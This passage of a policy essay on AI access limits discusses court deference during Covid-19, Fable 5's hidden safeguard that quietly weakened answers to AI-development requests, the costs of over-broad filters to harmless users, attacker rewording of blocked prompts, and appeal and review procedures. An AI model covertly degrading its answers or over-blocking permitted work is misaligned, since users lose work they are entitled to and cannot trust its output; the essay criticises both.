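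The same approach works for evidence about what a limit costs legitimate users. A developer could first have experts read a few hundred blocked requests, then build and test a narrower filter only if many of the requests look harmless. Suppose building and testing the filter costs $500,000, the current filter costs users $2 million a month, and there is a 30% chance that the test will lead to a filter that halves this loss for six months. The expected saving is $1.8 million, so the developer should run the test.

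### Deference during Covid-19

Courts don't always examine an authority's evidence closely. Mougan and colleagues explain that EU law gives regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments that a court could not improve on in hindsight. The European Court of Human Rights calls this kind of latitude the margin of appreciation, and gave governments a wide margin during the pandemic.

For several years, hardly anybody won a case against Covid-19 restrictions. In *Case of Communauté Genevoise d'Action Syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2022), a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights faulted a ban on gatherings that had lasted two and a half months without any judicial review of its proportionality. The Grand Chamber reversed the judgment in 2023, holding that the association that brought the case had not shown it was directly affected and had not first used the remedies available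 in Switzerland. Stoyanova found no case directly about Covid-19 restrictions, up to March 2024, that ended with the court finding a violation, and she criticised the court for avoiding the question of balance. An Austrian who challenged compulsory vaccination lost partly because the government had suspended the law before he applied and later repealed it. Stoyanova points out that, on that reasoning, hardly anybody could have challenged the law. A short access limit, like the 18-day order against Fable 5, could escape review in the same way.

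The European Court of Human Rights has since become stricter with authorities that don't explain their decisions. In the Hungarian case, it considered two bans. The first lasted three months in the spring of 2020, when scientists knew little about the virus and there was no vaccine. The court accepted that ban in principle and upheld mild penalties for three people who had protested by driving round a Budapest roundabout.

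The second ban began in November 2020 and lasted 193 days. An LGBTQI organisation wanted to hold a protest of at most 30 people, and a retired police officer wanted to hold one of ten, with everyone in masks and in their cars. The police replied that they could not consider the actual health risk of these protests because the ban had no exception for them, and the Hungarian courts agreed. The European court found a violation because neither the lawmakers nor the courts had shown that they had weighed the right to protest against the danger. It did not hold that a ban was unnecessary in the second wave. The court considered procedural safeguards more important when a government has a wide margin of discretion, so the government must be able to show how it reached its conclusions if it wants judges to trust them.

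### Whether a company deserves the same room

Anthropic can claim some of the same latitude. It knows more about its models than most reviewers do, and it has to choose safeguards for a new model before it knows how people will use it. If somebody reports a serious bypass of those safeguards, the company may have to act within hours.

But a government has a legal duty to protect people's lives, whereas a company is unelected and may profit from its own limits. A company can also often choose when the time pressure begins. Anthropic could have postponed Fable 5, an option Hungary did not have with the virus. Launching early with a crude filter may have been a good decision, but because Anthropic chose the timing, a shortage of time is a weaker excuse for a filter that blocks too much.

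A reviewer should trust a developer's technical judgment where the developer has tested it, for example on whether a new classifier is reliable enough to use. The reviewer should trust the developer less on how much a biologist's lost work matters, because the developer has no special expertise in that and no mandate from the people affected. The reviewer should also defer less to the developer as evidence from actual use comes in.

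### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

People can't challenge a limit they don't know about. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it had a safeguard against helping people build advanced AI models, for instance by designing AI chips or the systems that train the largest models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. The Stimson Center's account, mentioned earlier, is slightly wrong about this. The safeguards against copying the model were visible from the start, and the hidden one weakened answers without switching to an older model.

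Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even AI safety experts who usually side with the company objected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, but considers the hidden one damaging.

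Within two days, Anthropic apologised and switched the safeguard to the same visible fallback as its other filters. Companies that build software on Fable 5 get a response that gives the refusal category.

A user who is told that a request was blocked can reword it, try another model or complain. Without that notice, she may spend days looking for a mistake in her own work. The secrecy also affected people whose answers the safeguard never weakened. If Fable 5 gave poor answers to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, deliberate weakening would explain fewer than one in a hundred poor answers, but an engineer who got one could not tell whether it was deliberate.

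Notice does not make a limit proportionate. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The change does let AI researchers count the blocks and argue about them.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard, and Willison quotes it too. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and so block fewer harmless requests.

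Visible blocks do help attackers, because they show when to try again. If each new wording has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker who doesn't realise an answer has been weakened may stop after the first attempt.

Secrecy protects only while attackers can't recognise a bad answer. Someone building an AI model can run the code and compare it with another model's, so secrecy probably wouldn't have protected Anthropic for long. A flawed laboratory protocol is harder to recognise, so secrecy might work better there, but a harmless biologist would have as much trouble noticing the flaw and could waste months on it.

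Users can be better off with a visible safeguard than a hidden one, even if the visible one requires a broader filter. Suppose a hidden safeguard weakens the responses to 1,000 harmless requests, and the user loses ten hours to confusion each time. A visible safeguard blocks 8,000 harmless requests, but the user loses only six minutes each time. Users lose 10,000 hours in total with the hidden safeguard and 800 with the visible one.

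A developer can also give notice without publishing everything. The user needs to know that a block occurred, what subject triggered it and how to challenge it. She doesn't need the classifier's threshold or training examples, which would mostly help attackers, but the developer can show them to an independent reviewer in confidence. If the developer suspects a particular user of planning an attack, it could delay explaining its reasons while the authorities investigate, provided someone outside the company checks that it doesn't use this exception routinely.

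### Responsible Access Policies

The idea that developers should commit in advance to who gets what access dates back to at least November 2024. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) criticized developers for making these decisions in ways that were "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't say who would count as trusted.

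Under one proposal, each developer would adopt a Responsible Access Policy. The developer would test what a model can do under each form of access, such as chatting with it, retraining it or downloading its weights. It would also assess the skills, resources and goals of different groups of users. It would then commit to conditions for granting or withdrawing each form of access, and review its decisions as technology changed. In a report on each major decision, the developer would state what would change its mind.

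Kembery and Reed warned that a policy existing only on paper might weaken support for legislation without improving access decisions. Two years later, developers publish far more about who may apply than about how well their decisions work. The table compares Anthropic's cyber programme with OpenAI's, called Daybreak, using Anthropic's October guide and a help page OpenAI wrote before September 2026.

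| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed requirements for each tier | Published requirements, with separate approval for the higher level |
| Time for a decision | Targets for most applications | No fixed target |
| Reasons for a rejection | The guide promises a decision by email but no detailed reasons | Support staff cannot explain a result beyond the notice sent |
| Second chance | The applicant can reapply after seven days | No retries or appeals |
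| Share of applicants rejected | No published figure in the guide | No published figure on the help page |

Anthropic says elsewhere that its staff may consult identity records to review an appeal, so some form of appeal exists for identity checks. Reapplying is less useful than appealing if the first decision was wrong, because the same reviewer may repeat the mistake. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

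OpenAI's experience shows why an appeal is useful. It removed some people's access to Daybreak after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised for the error and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant complains that the website kept offering a retry while support staff said none was possible. The applicant found Anthropic's process much clearer. This is one person's account, but a second reviewer could have quickly established whether the website or the decision was wrong.

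Appeals cost money and let in some attackers. In the earlier vetting example, the developer rejected 1,500 legitimate applicants and four malicious ones. If all of them appeal and a second reviewer admits 60% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, the developer gains 900 legitimate users and an average of 0.4 malicious ones. If access is worth $2,000 a year to each legitimate user and each malicious user does $2 million of expected harm, the appeals bring $1.8 million of benefit and $800,000 of harm. At three hours each, the reviews cost about $540,000, so the appeals are still worthwhile. If a malicious user's expected harm were $4 million, they would not be, and the developer should then offer appeals only to applicants who have new evidence or can identify a specific error.

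### A record of the decision

A developer that writes down its reasons when it imposes a limit will find it harder to invent better ones later. Lutnick's June letter gave no reasons, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer. This hypothetical record is for a filter on questions about how viruses escape antibodies.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 1 March, only vetted users get answers on this subject |
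| Who decided | The head of safety, advised by two outside virologists |
| Aim | Keep people without virology training from making a more dangerous virus |
| Evidence of harm | In one trial, novices with the model wrote much better plans than novices with only the internet; moderate confidence |
| Alternative rejected | A narrower filter missed 8% of harmful test requests, compared with 1% for this one |
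| Expected loss | 4,000 researchers each lose two hours a month until they pass vetting |
| Notice | The user sees which subject triggered the block and how to apply for access |
| Appeal | A second reviewer replies within five working days |
| Review date | 1 June |

The developer could publish most of this and share the details of the harmful test requests only with an outside reviewer. Naming the decision-maker matters because someone has to answer for the result and readers can then see whether the sales department was involved.

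The review date guards against limits that outlast the reasons for them. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nemytov and Others v. Russia* (2025) notes that Moscow's pandemic ban on public events apparently lasted until at least the summer of 2023, and that St Petersburg extended its own to the end of 2025. The World Health Organization had ended the international emergency in May 2023. Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld the Hungarian ban but required lawmakers to check "at reasonable intervals" whether the circumstances still justified it.

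A limit could expire unless the developer renews it by its review date, which would keep the burden of proof on the developer. That is too risky for a filter on dangerous virology, because a missed meeting could expose the public to a serious threat. It would be safer for the developer to name in advance an outside reviewer who would decide whether the limit continues if the developer misses the date.

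Some events should reopen the decision sooner. The record should describe them precisely, since a developer can always deny that a change was "significant".

- **A better filter:** a new classifier misses no more than 1% of harmful test requests and blocks at most half as many harmless ones.
- **A rival release:** a model that anyone can use answers most of the blocked questions equally well.
- **Successful appeals:** the second reviewer reverses more than a fifth of rejections in a month.
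- **New evidence of danger:** a trial finds greater uplift than expected, or someone discovers a bypass that works on the whole subject.

The last event could lead to a stricter limit. A rival's release should start a review but not decide its result, because the developer should first ask whether the rival is about to add its own safeguards.

Regular reviews are still needed because a limit can gradually become unnecessary. Suppose each review costs $100,000, and a limit stops being justified after about a year and then costs users $1 million a month. With quarterly reviews, the developer spends about $400,000 and notices the change six weeks late on average, which costs users $1.5 million, for a total of $1.9 million. Reviewing every six months saves $200,000, but the average delay grows to three months and the total rises to $3.2 million.
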